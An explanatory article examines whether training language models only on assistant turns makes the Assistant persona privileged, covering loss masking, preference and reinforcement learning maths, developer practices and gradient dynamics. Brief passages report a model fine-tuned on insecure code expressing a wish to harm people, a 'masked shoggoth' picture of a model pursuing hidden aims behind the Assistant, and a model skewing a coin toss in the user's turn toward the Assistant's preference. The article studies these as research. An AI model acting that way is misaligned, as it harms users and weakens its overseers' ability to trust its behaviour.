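# Does training only on assistant turns make a language model privilege the assistant persona?

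## The Assistant, the user and the claim of privilege

A large language model is a program that takes a text and gives a probability for every possible next piece of it. Chat products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. The model processes a conversation as one continuous document, like a script with a part for a user and a part for an assistant. The product displays the lines that the model writes for the assistant. Developers usually fine-tune the model on such scripts and score its predictions only on the assistant's lines. Several philosophers and AI researchers think that this training gives the assistant character a special standing in the model that the user character and every other character lack.

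### From text prediction to chat

Models read text as tokens, short strings that are often a word or part of a word. For a text of tokens x₁, x₂, …, xₙ, the model supplies the probability of each token given all the tokens before it. Multiplied together, these give the probability of the whole text:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Software generates text by drawing a token from the model's distribution for the next position, adding it to the end of the text and running the model again. Pre-training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its computations, until it gives high probability to the tokens that come next in a large collection of books, articles, code and forum threads. The result is called a base model.

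A base model continues whatever text it receives. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) give the base model of Claude Sonnet 4.5 the opening of a story in which Linda wants her former colleague David to recommend her for a job. In the model's continuation, David is secretly a candidate for the same job, weighs friendship against ambition, and writes a lukewarm reference. Writing such a continuation well requires some model of what each character wants and knows.

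The same ability lets a base model act as a crude chatbot without further training, if it is given a dialogue between a person and a helpful assistant and continues it with the assistant's next line. In 2021, Askell and colleagues placed fourteen sample conversations before the real one so that a helpful reply became the likely continuation. Developers now also change the model's parameters through post-training, which covers everything they do after pre-training to turn a base model into a chat assistant: supervised fine-tuning on example replies, training on preferences between replies, and reinforcement learning, which makes replies that score well more likely.

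Post-training and later use both rely on a chat template, a fixed format in which special tokens mark which text belongs to the system, the user and the assistant. For example, a short transcript might be a single string that begins with a marker opening the system's turn, an instruction such as "You are a helpful assistant", and a closing marker. The user's turn follows in the same format and asks why bread dough has to rest. The string ends with the marker that opens the assistant's turn. The most likely continuation is an explanation of gluten in a patient, well-organised tone, followed by a closing marker.

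### The user is a predicted character too

Suppose the string stops one turn earlier, just after the marker that opens the user's turn. The model still has a distribution over next tokens, and sampling from it will often produce a plausible question for a chatbot. Users of chat products never see this, because the software leaves that turn to the person. The model also computes a prediction at every token of the person's message, but the software discards these predictions. Beckmann and Butlin (2026) point out in *Where is the Mind?* that information passes forward from token to token in the same way whether the model is generating text or receiving it, since both involve runs through the same weights.

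The user whose words the model predicts is a character, distinct from the real person typing, with a manner and a set of assumptions about the world. A persona here means the style, stated beliefs, preferences and self-description that a model's text shows in a given context. The predicted user has a persona that describes itself as human, asks for things, and often wants help with a program that doesn't run. The Assistant is the persona that the model normally shows in assistant turns, as distinct from the model itself.

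Definitions of "persona" vary. Beckmann and Butlin reserve the word for stable profiles that can be identified again in different contexts and read as characters with broadly coherent beliefs and values, which excludes many characters that a model can play. Researchers also disagree about what it means for a model to take on a persona. *Fictionalism about Personas* distinguishes three views: realism, on which the model has the persona's mental states; simulationism, on which it simulates the persona; and fictionalism, on which the persona is a fictional character that the model generates. The looser, trait-based definition is neutral among these views, so one can use it to compare the user with the Assistant without first deciding whether either has a mind.

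### What privilege would look like

Persona privilege is the idea that a chat model treats the Assistant differently from the other personas it can produce. There is little reason to expect this in a base model, which *On the functional self of LLMs* describes as something like a simulator of every person and process behind its training data, with no reason to identify with any of them. Treating the Assistant differently could mean several things, which require different measurements.

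Privilege could appear in the model's token probabilities. In assistant text, the model might put most of its probability on one or two tokens, while in a comparable passage by another character it spreads the probability over a dozen. Researchers measure this with entropy, which is low when the probability is concentrated and high when it is spread out. To count as privilege, the effect has to be specific to the Assistant. A model that became more confident about all text after post-training would have lost diversity without privileging the Assistant.

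Privilege could also mean that the Assistant's traits are stable. A stable Assistant would stay in character through long conversations and hostile prompts, even when given cues that would pull a pirate or a professor out of role. A related idea is that a model needs very little prompting to play the Assistant, but needs a long description to play, say, a retired Norwegian ferry captain in as much detail. The evidence for stability is mixed. *The Assistant Axis* (2026), a study of how models represent different characters internally, suggests that post-training steers a model toward one region of "persona space" but "only loosely tethers" it there.

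The difference might also lie in the network's internal mechanisms. Post-training could build components used only for assistant text, or components that switch off the processes that would otherwise let another character take over during the assistant's turn. Two models could then write equally good assistant replies and equally good user questions but use different mechanisms to produce them.

Dominance is a stronger claim than any of these. Here the Assistant's traits or purposes affect text that belongs to other speakers. It has at least four variants, and evidence for one is often no evidence for another:

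- Overgeneralization, where the Assistant's habits turn up everywhere. A medieval sermon acquires bullet points, or a villain in a thriller stops to recommend professional help.
- Regression of other personas, where the model loses its grip on anyone else. Asked to continue a user's message, it repeats itself, breaks into fragments or drops into the assistant's voice.
- Resource monopolization, where the text of other speakers looks normal but the computation behind it serves the Assistant. While reading a question, the model would mostly be preparing the answer.
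- Agentic spillover, where the Assistant's goals steer what other characters say or what happens to them, even in text that keeps those characters' own style.

Regression is the variant most easily mistaken for a stronger effect. If a chat model writes poor user messages, the cause may be forgetting, which involves no Assistant trait. Agentic spillover is the opposite extreme, because it requires a preference of the Assistant's to affect text outside the Assistant's turns. General damage to the model would not produce that effect.

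### The argument from one-sided training

The case for expecting privilege starts from how post-training works, and it can be set out in steps.

1. The training loss, the error score that training drives down, counts only the assistant's tokens. The model reads the system's and the user's tokens as context, with no score for predicting them.
2. Each update to the parameters therefore serves to improve the assistant's text, by whatever standard the developer has chosen.
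3. Over many updates the model becomes tuned toward the Assistant.
4. Its prediction of the user's text gets no such training.
5. The model therefore ends up treating the Assistant differently from the user and from the other characters it can produce.

Nobody disputes the opening premise, which describes a common practice. The word "tuned", however, is ambiguous. If it means only that the model has become better at assistant turns, the conclusion is true but uninteresting, since a model fine-tuned on sonnets also becomes better at sonnets. If it means that the model now relates to the Assistant in a new way, improvement alone doesn't establish that. The step about the user's text also has a gap. Training that doesn't target user text directly can still change how the model produces it a great deal, because the same parameters produce both user and assistant text.

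The argument's proponents differ in how much weight they give it. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that the things people talk to are "quasi-agents" with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (2025) quotes the definition that a system has a quasi-belief when its behaviour can be interpreted as belief, whether or not any mental state lies behind it. By that standard, a robot vacuum cleaner with a map has quasi-beliefs about the flat. A chat model's script contains two speakers, the human and the Assistant, which raises the question of whose quasi-beliefs the model has. Chalmers answers that it has the Assistant's, and one of his two reasons is that post-training has fine-tuned only the Assistant persona. He states this claim about training without hedging.

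*On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* objects that a single prompt can reverse these quasi-beliefs. A model told to play a villain will express a villain's opinions. On this view, the Assistant's opinions belong to a default scenario, "a conversation between a human and a helpful AI assistant", and last as long as that scenario does. This objection concerns stability and leaves open whether the default itself has a special place in the model.

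*From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) makes the most explicit appeal to the training procedure, and also the most cautious. It says that post-training typically trains only the Assistant's outputs, "breaking the symmetry between the Assistant and other characters", and that "in principle" this could change how the model relates to that character. G. and Lindsey also give a second possible cause, which is that developers select the Assistant's outputs for success at tasks or for human approval, whereas pre-training only trains the model to produce likely text. From this they hypothesize that a trained model might move from simulating a character to "enacting" it, with its outputs functioning as actions that shape its own later inputs. In explaining their experimental results, they again name both the selection of the data and the restriction to assistant turns as possible causes,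 without choosing between them. A companion paper, *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (G., 2026), starts from the premise that the Assistant is the character post-training "mainly shapes", and tests how the model uses that character as a reference.

Beckmann and Butlin conclude that in a post-trained model the helpful assistant is "a privileged persona", but they reach this by a different argument. They argue that post-training shifts the weight of the model's whole repertoire toward the assistant role. They also recognise a second privileged persona, an "evil" one that emerges when developers fine-tune a model on narrow bad behaviour such as writing insecure code, even though no developer sets out to train it. If this persona too is privileged, then privilege in their sense comes from how strongly and repeatably a persona takes hold, and the choice of which tokens to score cannot fully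 explain it.

Models may also privilege the Assistant because developers deliberately train them to stay in its character when users try to talk them out of it. Such examples could make a model very stable even if the loss covered every token in the transcript. Researchers who find a stable Assistant therefore need to rule out this explanation before crediting the assistant-only loss. The training procedure gives a reason to test whether models privilege the Assistant, and in which way, but only empirical evidence can answer those questions.

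### The persona selection model

Judging a claim of privilege requires an account of what a chat model would be like without it. The clearest is the persona selection model, which Marks and colleagues present as a name for an idea that many others had already discussed. On this account, a model learns in pre-training to simulate many characters, including real people, fictional figures and AI systems. Post-training then refines the model's picture of one of them, the Assistant, and users mainly interact with that character. Anthropic's *persona selection model*, a plain-language account of the theory, describes the Assistant before post-training as "pure roleplay" and holds that the basic picture stays the same afterwards.

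The idea can be written as a weighted sum over characters k:

P(next token | context) = Σₖ P(k | context) × P(next token | k, context)

This formula is an idealisation, and a real network need not compute any such sum, but it shows where post-training can act. Post-training can raise the weight of helpful characters when the context is an assistant turn, or it can revise what those characters would say. In a user's turn the context indicates a different speaker, so the weight should fall on people who write to chatbots, and the Assistant's wishes should not affect the words. The privilege that Beckmann and Butlin describe fits this formula as a large weight on one term, but enaction and agentic spillover do not fit. G. and Lindsey also draw this contrast, writing that on the selection view the model "has no special identification with this character".

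Much of the support for the theory comes from how fine-tuning generalises. For a training example with prompt x and response y, Marks and colleagues ask what sort of character would say y in reply to x, and predict that training on the pair makes the Assistant more like that character. Fine-tuning on insecure code can lead a model to express a wish to harm people, presumably because someone who plants security holes is more likely to be malicious. If the prompt openly asks for insecure code, this broad malice does not appear, even though the response, which is the only text scored, is the same. What the model learns about the character therefore depends on the meaning of the whole exchange.

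Another experiment they cite shows influence in the opposite direction, from descriptive text to the assistant's replies. Berglund and colleagues trained a model on many paraphrases of a statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to answer as Pangolin, the model answered in German, even though that training included no examples of German replies. If training on descriptions can change the assistant's replies, it would be surprising if training on the assistant's replies never changed how the model writes other text.

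The main question Marks and colleagues leave open about their theory is how exhaustive it is, meaning whether the Assistant accounts for all of the model's agency. They describe two opposite answers. In one, which borrows the internet image of a masked shoggoth (a formless monster from horror fiction), the model has its own aims and performs the Assistant to further them. In the other, the model is like an operating system or simulation engine that runs the Assistant, with no purpose beyond working out what the Assistant would probably do. Dominance matches neither picture well, because it involves the Assistant's own purposes shaping text outside the Assistant's turns. Marks and colleagues report a possible instance, in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes a coin toss in the user's turn with the result that the Assistant would presumably prefer. They also leave open how the answer may change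 as models grow and training methods develop.

The answer affects both welfare assessments and safety work. Anthropic's assessments of its models' welfare include interviews with Claude, but only the Assistant character answers. *Do bots feel bad?* (2026) considers a reading on which a chat model's apparent feelings are "fictional states attributed by the model to the Assistant character"; if that is right, a contented Assistant is weak evidence about anything else in the system. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) supports this concern to some extent. It describes experiments in which models adopted characters whose beliefs differ from the modern consensus, while probes read the models' internal activations to check what they represented as true. Prompting and supervised fine-tuning changed what the models said but had little effect on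 those representations, whereas the training that produces broad misalignment shifted them considerably. Played characters are an imperfect guide to the Assistant, which has had far more training, but the result shows that a persona's statements can differ from the model's own representations. For safety, developers test and correct the Assistant. If the Assistant is dominant, its good and bad qualities will both carry over when the same model plays a simulated user or continues a raw document. If it is not, good conduct in the assistant's turn offers much less assurance about what the model will write there.

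## Which tokens are trained in fine-tuning and preference training

The argument for persona privilege assumes that the training loss counts only the assistant's tokens. In supervised fine-tuning, developers choose which tokens count by setting a loss mask, a list with a one or a zero for each token. Preference training and reinforcement learning exclude the user's tokens for mathematical reasons, mostly without needing a mask. The assumption is broadly right, but it has exceptions, and some of them affect what one can conclude from a finished model's behaviour.

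### The masked loss

Supervised fine-tuning keeps the objective of pre-training, next-token prediction, and applies it to example conversations. For conversations with several turns, Wang, Ivison and colleagues (2023), in *How Far Can Camels Go?*, write the loss as a sum over all the tokens t₁, …, tₙ in which only some terms count:

L = −Σⱼ mⱼ × log p(tⱼ | t₁, …, tⱼ₋₁)

Here mⱼ is 1 if token j belongs to an assistant reply and 0 otherwise, and log is the natural logarithm. The lower the probability the model gave a scored token, the more that token adds to the loss. Training software often divides the sum by the number of scored tokens to get a mean, as *Recurrent Looped Transformer* (2026) does in its version of the formula.

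Suppose a user's message has two tokens and the reply has three, and the model gives them these probabilities:

| Token | Speaker | Probability | −log p | Mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | User | 0.1 | 2.303 | 0 |
| 2 | User | 0.2 | 1.609 | 0 |
| 3 | Assistant | 0.5 | 0.693 | 1 |
| 4 | Assistant | 0.25 | 1.386 | 1 |
| 5 | Assistant | 0.5 | 0.693 | 1 |

The assistant-only loss is 0.924, the mean of the last three values. The full-sequence loss, the mean of all five, is 1.337. If a parameter update raised the probability of the first user token from 0.1 to 0.9, the full-sequence loss would fall to 0.897, but the assistant-only loss would stay at 0.924. The assistant-only loss would also be unchanged if that probability fell to one in a million. Any change in how well the model predicts user turns is therefore a side effect of assistant-only training, because the loss doesn't measure those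 predictions.

The mask also increases the weight of each remaining token. If three of five tokens are the assistant's, each has a weight of one third in the masked mean and one fifth in the full mean. An experimenter who turns on the mask without correcting for this both removes the user's tokens from the loss and gives each assistant token more weight.

Setting a token's mask to zero removes that token's own term from the loss and has no other effect. *Recurrent Looped Transformer* explains that, in an unusual model design, the user, system and tool tokens still update the model's internal state, and gradients (the directions in which training adjusts the parameters) flow back from the assistant's loss through those updates. Gradients also flow back through the masked tokens in ordinary transformers. Training therefore also changes how the model processes the user's text, in whatever way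 lowers the loss on the reply.

Training code usually applies the mask by editing the list of target tokens. *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) describes a typical procedure. The software formats everything up to the assistant's turn with the chat template, counts the tokens, and replaces the targets for that stretch with −100, which the loss function skips.

### Markers, tool outputs and earlier replies

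Wang and colleagues compute the loss on every token between the marker that opens an assistant turn and the marker that opens the next user turn. This includes the end-of-text marker that closes the reply but not the marker that opens it. This matches how chat software works. The template code in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) adds a role header to every message and then opens a new assistant turn, so in normal use the model never has to predict who speaks next. The model must still produce the closing marker to end its reply.

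Other developers mask different tokens. Bielik's developers masked control tokens as well as user instructions when training the language model (*Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report*, 2025). In *Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions*, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2024) add the user's text back into the loss but also leave out the template's tokens. "Loss on every token" therefore often means every token except the template's. In all these setups, the chat data doesn't train the model to predict that a user is about to speak.

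Many assistants now call tools, such as a search engine or a code interpreter. The assistant writes the call, but the result comes from outside, so the transcript has a third kind of text. *ScienceIDE* (2026) describes a setup in which the loss covers the assistant's actions and tool calls but not the observations that come back, and *MIRA* (2026) describes one that masks system, user and tool-result tokens. A practical guide, *What Broke & Why* (2026), warns that a model trained on tool outputs learns to "hallucinate the environment". It invents prices and confirmation pages instead of waiting for the tool's results, and the loss still falls smoothly, so the problem is easy to miss.

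Developers differ more on whether to train on earlier assistant replies. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes two chat models trained from the same checkpoint on the same mix of data. The loss covers every assistant turn for the model that answers directly, but only the final turn and its reasoning for the model that reasons first. For the reasoning model, the developers turn each long conversation into up to five training samples so that successive replies each appear as the final turn.

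*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Meta, 2024) divides each fine-tuning example into a final response and a context, which contains all the earlier turns. The average example has 846 tokens, of which 310 are in the final response. Meta masks the loss on "prompt tokens". If that term covers the whole context, the loss counts about 37% of the tokens, and the Assistant's earlier replies in an example would be masked along with the user's messages.

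Developers also mask assistant text that they consider bad. *3DCodeFactory* (2026) masks assistant turns that crash a program, leak raw formatting tags or repeat the same reasoning in a loop, but still applies the loss to later turns that diagnose and correct the error. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) applies the loss only to "assistant spans that should be learned". Masking a failed reply is itself a way of selecting data, which makes the mask harder to separate from the selection of training data. It also means the model is trained to act as a competent Assistant in particular, while the failed replies remain in its context.

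### Why the prompt drops out of preference training

After supervised fine-tuning, many developers train on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one chosen and one rejected. A common method is direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning. It compares the model with a reference model, normally a frozen copy from before this stage. For a prompt x and an answer y, define a score

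s(y) = log p(y | x) − log p_ref(y | x)

which is positive if training has made the answer more likely than it was under the reference model. The loss for a pair is

L = −log σ(β × [s(chosen) − s(rejected)])

where σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1 and β is a constant that sets the scale. The loss falls as the chosen answer gains on the rejected one.

The prompt appears in this formula only as a condition. Suppose, though, that a programmer forgets the mask and computes the log-probability of the whole transcript. By the rule for multiplying probabilities,

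log p(x, y) = log p(x) + log p(y | x)

so each score gains the same extra term, d = log p(x) − log p_ref(x). The bracket becomes [d + s(chosen)] − [d + s(rejected)], and d cancels. Take the two user tokens from the example above, which have a joint probability of 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02. If training doubled this to 0.04, both scores would rise by 0.693 and the loss would not change. Since the cancellation holds for any value of d, the gradient through the prompt's own probability is zero as well.

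Rafailov and colleagues prove that two reward functions produce the same preferences between answers and the same optimal model if they differ by an amount that depends only on the prompt. Preference data of this kind can teach a model which answer is better, but not which questions people are likely to ask.

The cancellation applies to everything the two transcripts share, which can include the Assistant's earlier replies. Meta, for example, splits its preference dialogues into one example per turn and puts the previous dialogue into the prompt. The cancellation doesn't apply if the transcripts diverge early and then contain different user messages. It can also fail in variants of DPO, such as the length-normalised version AI2 uses to train its fully open OLMo models. The mask matters there, because leaving the prompt in and dividing each score by the length of the whole transcript would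 prevent the cancellation. With a two-token prompt and answers of three and eight tokens, the extra 0.693 would add 0.139 to one score and 0.069 to the other.

Meta made two further changes to DPO. The first adds an ordinary prediction loss on the chosen answer, with a weight of 0.2, partly to keep that answer's probability from falling. This loss has no rejected answer to cancel out the prompt, so a mask has to determine which tokens it covers. The second change masks the headers and end markers in both answers, because including them in the DPO loss could make the models repeat themselves at the end of a reply or stop abruptly. Meta hypothesizes that the DPO loss pushes the probability of the same marker up in one answer and down in the other. The terms for an end marker don't cancel as the prompt's do, because the marker follows different text in each answer.

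### Reinforcement learning and the drift penalty

In reinforcement learning the model's own answers earn the reward, while the user's tokens are inputs from the environment, like the position of the pieces when a chess program comes to move. The probability of a whole conversation is a product of two kinds of factor:

P(conversation) = Π P_env(user and tool tokens) × Π p_θ(assistant tokens)

Each factor is conditional on the text before it, and θ stands for the model's parameters. A policy-gradient method takes the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum, and asks how that sum changes with θ. The environment's factors don't contain θ, so they vanish. The update for one conversation is

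A × Σ ∇ log p_θ(token | everything before it)

with the sum running over the assistant's tokens only. The symbol ∇ stands for the gradient with respect to θ, and A is the advantage, a measure of how much better the answer did than expected. *Olmo 3* (2025) defines the advantage as the answer's reward minus the mean reward of a group of answers to the same prompt. If one of four answers is correct and earns a reward of 1 while the others earn 0, its advantage is 0.75 and theirs is −0.25. Training raises the probability of the tokens in the correct answer and lowers it for the rest.

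When the model gives a good answer, it would make no sense to raise its probabilities for the user's tokens too, because it did not choose the question. User tokens would count as actions only if the model wrote the user's turns during training and the reward depended on how it wrote them.

Many recipes add a penalty for drifting away from a reference model, and one might expect it to protect the model's picture of users. In the standard objective, which Rafailov and colleagues set out, training maximises

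E[r(x, y)] − β × KL(p(y | x) ‖ p_ref(y | x))

Here E is an average over prompts x from a dataset and answers y from the model, r is the reward, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The divergence compares the two models' answers to a prompt and has no term for the prompt itself, so a model's predictions of user text could change completely without adding to the penalty, as long as its answers stayed the same. The penalty limits changes to user-turn prediction only indirectly, by discouraging some changes to parameters that user and assistant text share.

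The penalty's strength also varies. The *Qwen Technical Report* (2023) reports a coefficient of 0.04 for Alibaba's first Qwen models. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026), a controlled study of OLMo 2, lists a value of 0.01. Olmo 3's developers removed the penalty to allow less restricted updates.

The Qwen team also added gradients from pre-training text to its reinforcement learning to limit the loss of other abilities, and found that this required far more pre-training data than reinforcement-learning data. Pre-training text comes from many kinds of writers and has no assistant template to single out one speaker, so post-training did not train those models only to write as the Assistant.

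### Why practitioners mask

Developers usually apply the mask because they want a model that answers requests and don't need it to write them. In a post on the forum LessWrong, Sam Marks, a co-author of *The Persona Selection Model*, calls training on whole chat transcripts "by far, the most common mistake" he sees in empirical alignment research, and says it turns up in almost every project he supervises. In his example, a user asks for a joke and the assistant refuses to engage in humour, and only the words of the refusal should count in the loss. In a longer conversation, researchers can either compute the loss on all the assistant's replies together or treat each reply as a separate training example.

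Marks adds an anecdote from 2021, when a friend of his left out the mask while training a customer-service model. During a demonstration for a potential client, the model made an extremely inappropriate sexual comment. The friend eventually worked out that a user had once said this to the model. The missing mask explains only part of the failure. A model that had learned user text but kept the two roles apart should have produced the comment in the user's turn. The separation of roles must therefore have failed too, perhaps because the format marked the speakers poorly or the model had learned the format badly.

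One commenter doubted that including the user's tokens is generally a mistake in practice. The commenter pointed out that models often improve when they train on related side tasks, and that pre-training relies on the same principle. When asked how far the warning applied to deployed products, Marks replied that he had mainly meant research and would be "mildly surprised (but not shocked)" if the practice often caused strange effects in commercial settings.

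Other participants in the thread gave reasons specific to research. One had found that masking made it easier to teach a model a new behaviour without damaging its other abilities, especially when the transcripts contained long system prompts. Researchers often train small add-on modules instead of the whole network, and learning to predict irrelevant text may use up the modules' limited capacity. Training on the same system prompt in many transcripts also encourages the model to memorise it word for word.

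Another commenter had discovered that someone else's project was missing the mask on user tokens because an interpretability tool showed that the model had "weirdly strong expectations" about the human's behaviour before the human had written anything. This evidence is informal, but it suggests that training on user tokens affects how a model predicts user turns in a way that masked training doesn't.

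Some user text may also be trained on despite the mask. One participant noted that assistants often quote the user's request in their replies, sometimes whole paragraphs of it, and wondered whether a model could learn to imitate users this way. The same participant suggested that it might not, because learning when to copy a passage from the context may not teach a model to write a similar passage from scratch.

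Not all well-known open models were trained with masking. *LIONs* (2024) reports that developers who packed several conversations into one training sequence usually computed the loss on every token, while those who padded each conversation to a fixed length usually masked the prompts. Alpaca and Vicuna, two early open chat models, used the mask. Experiments have given conflicting results about which choice produces the better assistant, so an outsider can't tell from a model's quality alone which one its developer made.

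iLLaDA, the model described in *Improved Large Language Diffusion Models* (2026), is a clear exception to training only on assistant turns. It is a diffusion language model, which learns to fill in hidden tokens anywhere in a text. During fine-tuning, its developers hide tokens in both prompts and responses, so the model is trained to reconstruct both.

### What is known about particular models

Most experiments on persona privilege use a few model families. Public evidence that the developers used assistant-only loss in supervised fine-tuning is stronger for some of these families than for others.

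| Model | Evidence for assistant-only loss |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | Meta's own report |
| Llama 3 | Presumed from Llama 3.1 |
| Qwen (2023) | The Qwen team's own report |
| Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3 | Presumed |
| Qwen 3.5 | Second-hand statement |
| Olmo 3 | Strong indirect evidence |
| Gemma, gpt-oss and Claude | Presumed |

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports results for the 3.1 release. The original Llama 3 models came out a few months earlier, and the report doesn't strictly rule out that they were trained with a different loss mask, though that would be surprising.

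The 2023 Qwen report specifies loss masks on the system and user inputs. The *Qwen2 Technical Report* (2024) gives the number of examples, the number of passes through them and the learning rate for supervised fine-tuning, but does not mention a mask. Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3 presumably use masks too, judging by the 2023 recipe and common practice. The evidence for Qwen 3.5 comes from a paper by outside researchers, *From Repositories to Training Environments* (2026), which describes a fine-tuning run with loss on the assistant's text and tool calls, "following the Qwen3.5 multi-turn objective".

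*What Broke & Why* reports that Qwen 3.5's chat template lacks the tags that a popular training library uses to locate the assistant's tokens. As a result, fine-tuning with assistant-only loss either stops with an error or continues with a mask that selects no tokens. The Qwen team declined to add the tags, saying that masking is the training software's job. A paper that reports assistant-only loss on this model is more convincing if the researchers checked how many tokens the mask selected.

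The Olmo 3 report describes its fine-tuning data in detail, but the evidence about masking comes from related models. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) notes that its fine-tuning token counts include "masked tokens (e.g. prompts)", and it derives one of those counts from the Olmo 3 figure of 45.4 billion. The main differences it lists between the Olmo Hybrid and Olmo 3 fine-tuning setups are in how work is divided among processors and how memory is managed. The controlled study of OLMo 2 also reports that fine-tuning used prediction loss on assistant tokens. Taken together, this evidence makes it very likely that Olmo 3's fine-tuning masked prompts too.

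Google's first *Gemma* (2024) report explains the markers for user and model turns and states that both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning use them. The markers don't establish which tokens count in the loss, so the masking of user turns is only presumed for Gemma, as it is for OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models. For Claude, Marks's advice and G. and Lindsey's remark that post-training typically trains only the Assistant's outputs show what Anthropic researchers regard as normal, but neither is a published recipe for a particular Claude model. Off-the-shelf recipes also support training on assistant turns, as Thinking Machines' *Chat SFT* does with a base model, but they describe what their users do, not what the large developers did.

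### Chat text before fine-tuning

A model can also learn to write user turns before supervised fine-tuning begins. Many developers now add a stage called mid-training, in which a base model continues ordinary next-token prediction on a smaller collection of high-quality text. *Safety Mid-Training* restricts the loss to the assistant's tokens only during the later fine-tuning. If the mid-training data includes conversations, the model is trained directly on the user's words.

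This appears to have happened with Olmo 3. Its developers put instruction data and reasoning traces into the mid-training mix. In a comparison, adding them raised the average score on the developers' base-model tests from 48.8 to 50.7. The developers also tested whether to keep the chat template. When the data included the template's special tokens, the model produced those tokens in its answers, and its score on a set of school mathematics problems fell from 49.43 to 0, mainly because the scoring software could no longer find the answers. With a template in ordinary text, the score was 46.02. The developers then removed the template and special tokens and separated the parts of each example with line breaks. The Olmo 3 base model has therefore seen many requests followed by helpful answers, but without the role markers that a later experiment would use to open a user's turn.

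Other developers introduce the markers before fine-tuning. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes adding special tokens for multi-turn chats at mid-training. The *PLaMo 2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a separator token used even earlier, in pre-training data that included questions and answers. The model's later chat template uses the same token, and the developers credit pre-training with "certain chat capabilities". For such models, the distinction between a base model and a chat model is less clear, as is whether only the Assistant received training in the chat format.

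Models may also learn from user turns in ordinary web text. People have posted their chatbot conversations publicly since the first popular chatbots appeared, and Wang and colleagues drew 168,864 training examples from one collection, ShareGPT. Recent web crawls may contain similar transcripts, with neither speaker masked. Llama, Qwen, Gemma, gpt-oss and Claude may therefore have learned to write convincing user messages before post-training, and any study of their user turns has to allow for this. Measuring what post-training changed requires comparing the chat model with its own base model.

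Models with public training data allow a more direct check. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) describes an experiment on OLMo 2, whose developers released the full training mixture, including 939,000 supervised fine-tuning examples. The researchers gave the model only the markers that start a document and open a user's turn, so it had to write both the question and the answer. One can then search the released data to see whether a question the model writes also appeared earlier in training, in text with loss on every token, or only in user turns masked from the loss.

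## What follows in theory from training only the Assistant's tokens

The loss mask alone does not imply either conclusion of the argument from one-sided training, namely that the model's prediction of user text stays the same and that the Assistant gains a special standing. The same parameters produce every speaker's text, so an update that makes a reply more likely can also change the probability of a user's message. The size of that change depends on how much the two predictions rely on the same parameters.

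### How an update on a reply moves user text

The model computes a raw score, or logit, for each possible next token, then converts these scores into probabilities. The higher a token's logit is compared with the others, the higher its probability.

Take one step of gradient descent on the assistant-only loss L. The parameters θ change by −η∇L, where the learning rate η sets the size of the step. Let z_u be the logit of some token in the user's turn. To a first approximation, it changes by

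Δz_u ≈ −η × (∇z_u · ∇L)

The loss depends on the parameters only through the logits at positions where the model predicts an assistant token, so its gradient is a sum over those logits:

Δz_u ≈ η × Σⱼ (∇z_u · ∇zⱼ) × (yⱼ − pⱼ)

Here j runs over every candidate token at every such position, pⱼ is the probability the model gave that candidate, and yⱼ is 1 for the token that came next and 0 for the rest. The dot product ∇z_u · ∇zⱼ measures the overlap between the two gradients. It is positive if parameter changes that raise one logit also raise the other, and negative if they lower it. The last factor is the model's error on the reply, which shrinks during training.

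Training can change the model's prediction for the user's token even though that token has no error term of its own. The prediction stays the same only if the token's overlaps with the Assistant's tokens are zero or happen to cancel, and the mask doesn't cause either.

*Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) bases its account of fine-tuning on this kind of expression. Ren's doctoral thesis, *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), which includes the joint work, writes it out token by token for log-probabilities. Each term multiplies the error by the gradient overlap (the empirical neural tangent kernel) and by a correction that accounts for the probabilities at a position adding up to one. Because of this correction, a token becomes more likely only if the change in its logit exceeds the probability-weighted average change.

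The expression leaves out terms proportional to the square of the learning rate. These are small for a single step but can matter over a long training run, as Ren acknowledges. To reason about many steps, Ren also assumes that the relative influence of one example on others stays fairly stable during training.

The thesis illustrates the effect with a network that classifies handwritten digits. After one update on an image of a 4, the network assigns more probability to the label "4" when given a 9, while its prediction for a 0 hardly changes. Like a masked user token, the 9 had no part in the loss, but its prediction changed because the network processes it similarly to the 4.

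Ren and Sutherland fine-tuned Pythia and Qwen 1.5 language models, with 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters, each on 5,000 prompts with preferred answers. For 500 of those prompts, they also tracked the probability each model assigned to other texts as replies. Paraphrases of the preferred answer became more likely at first and less likely later. Scrambled, ungrammatical text became steadily less likely. Answers to other prompts in the training set became more likely throughout training, although they made no sense as replies.

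Ren gives two reasons why the misplaced answer becomes more likely. It resembles the target, and the model is also learning it under the prompt it belongs to. Ren suggests that some hallucinations arise this way, when a model repeats a phrase that was correct in a different context.

These results show that text can gain probability in contexts where it doesn't belong. However, every text that Ren and Sutherland tracked was in the answer position, so the experiments don't measure how far the effect carries across a role marker. Researchers could measure that directly by taking the dot product of the gradient of a user-token logit and the gradient of the assistant-only loss in the same model. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), which deals with chat models that refuse harmless requests, uses the formula similarly to measure how training on one prompt changes the prediction after another.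 It considers only the first token of the reply to keep the calculation manageable.

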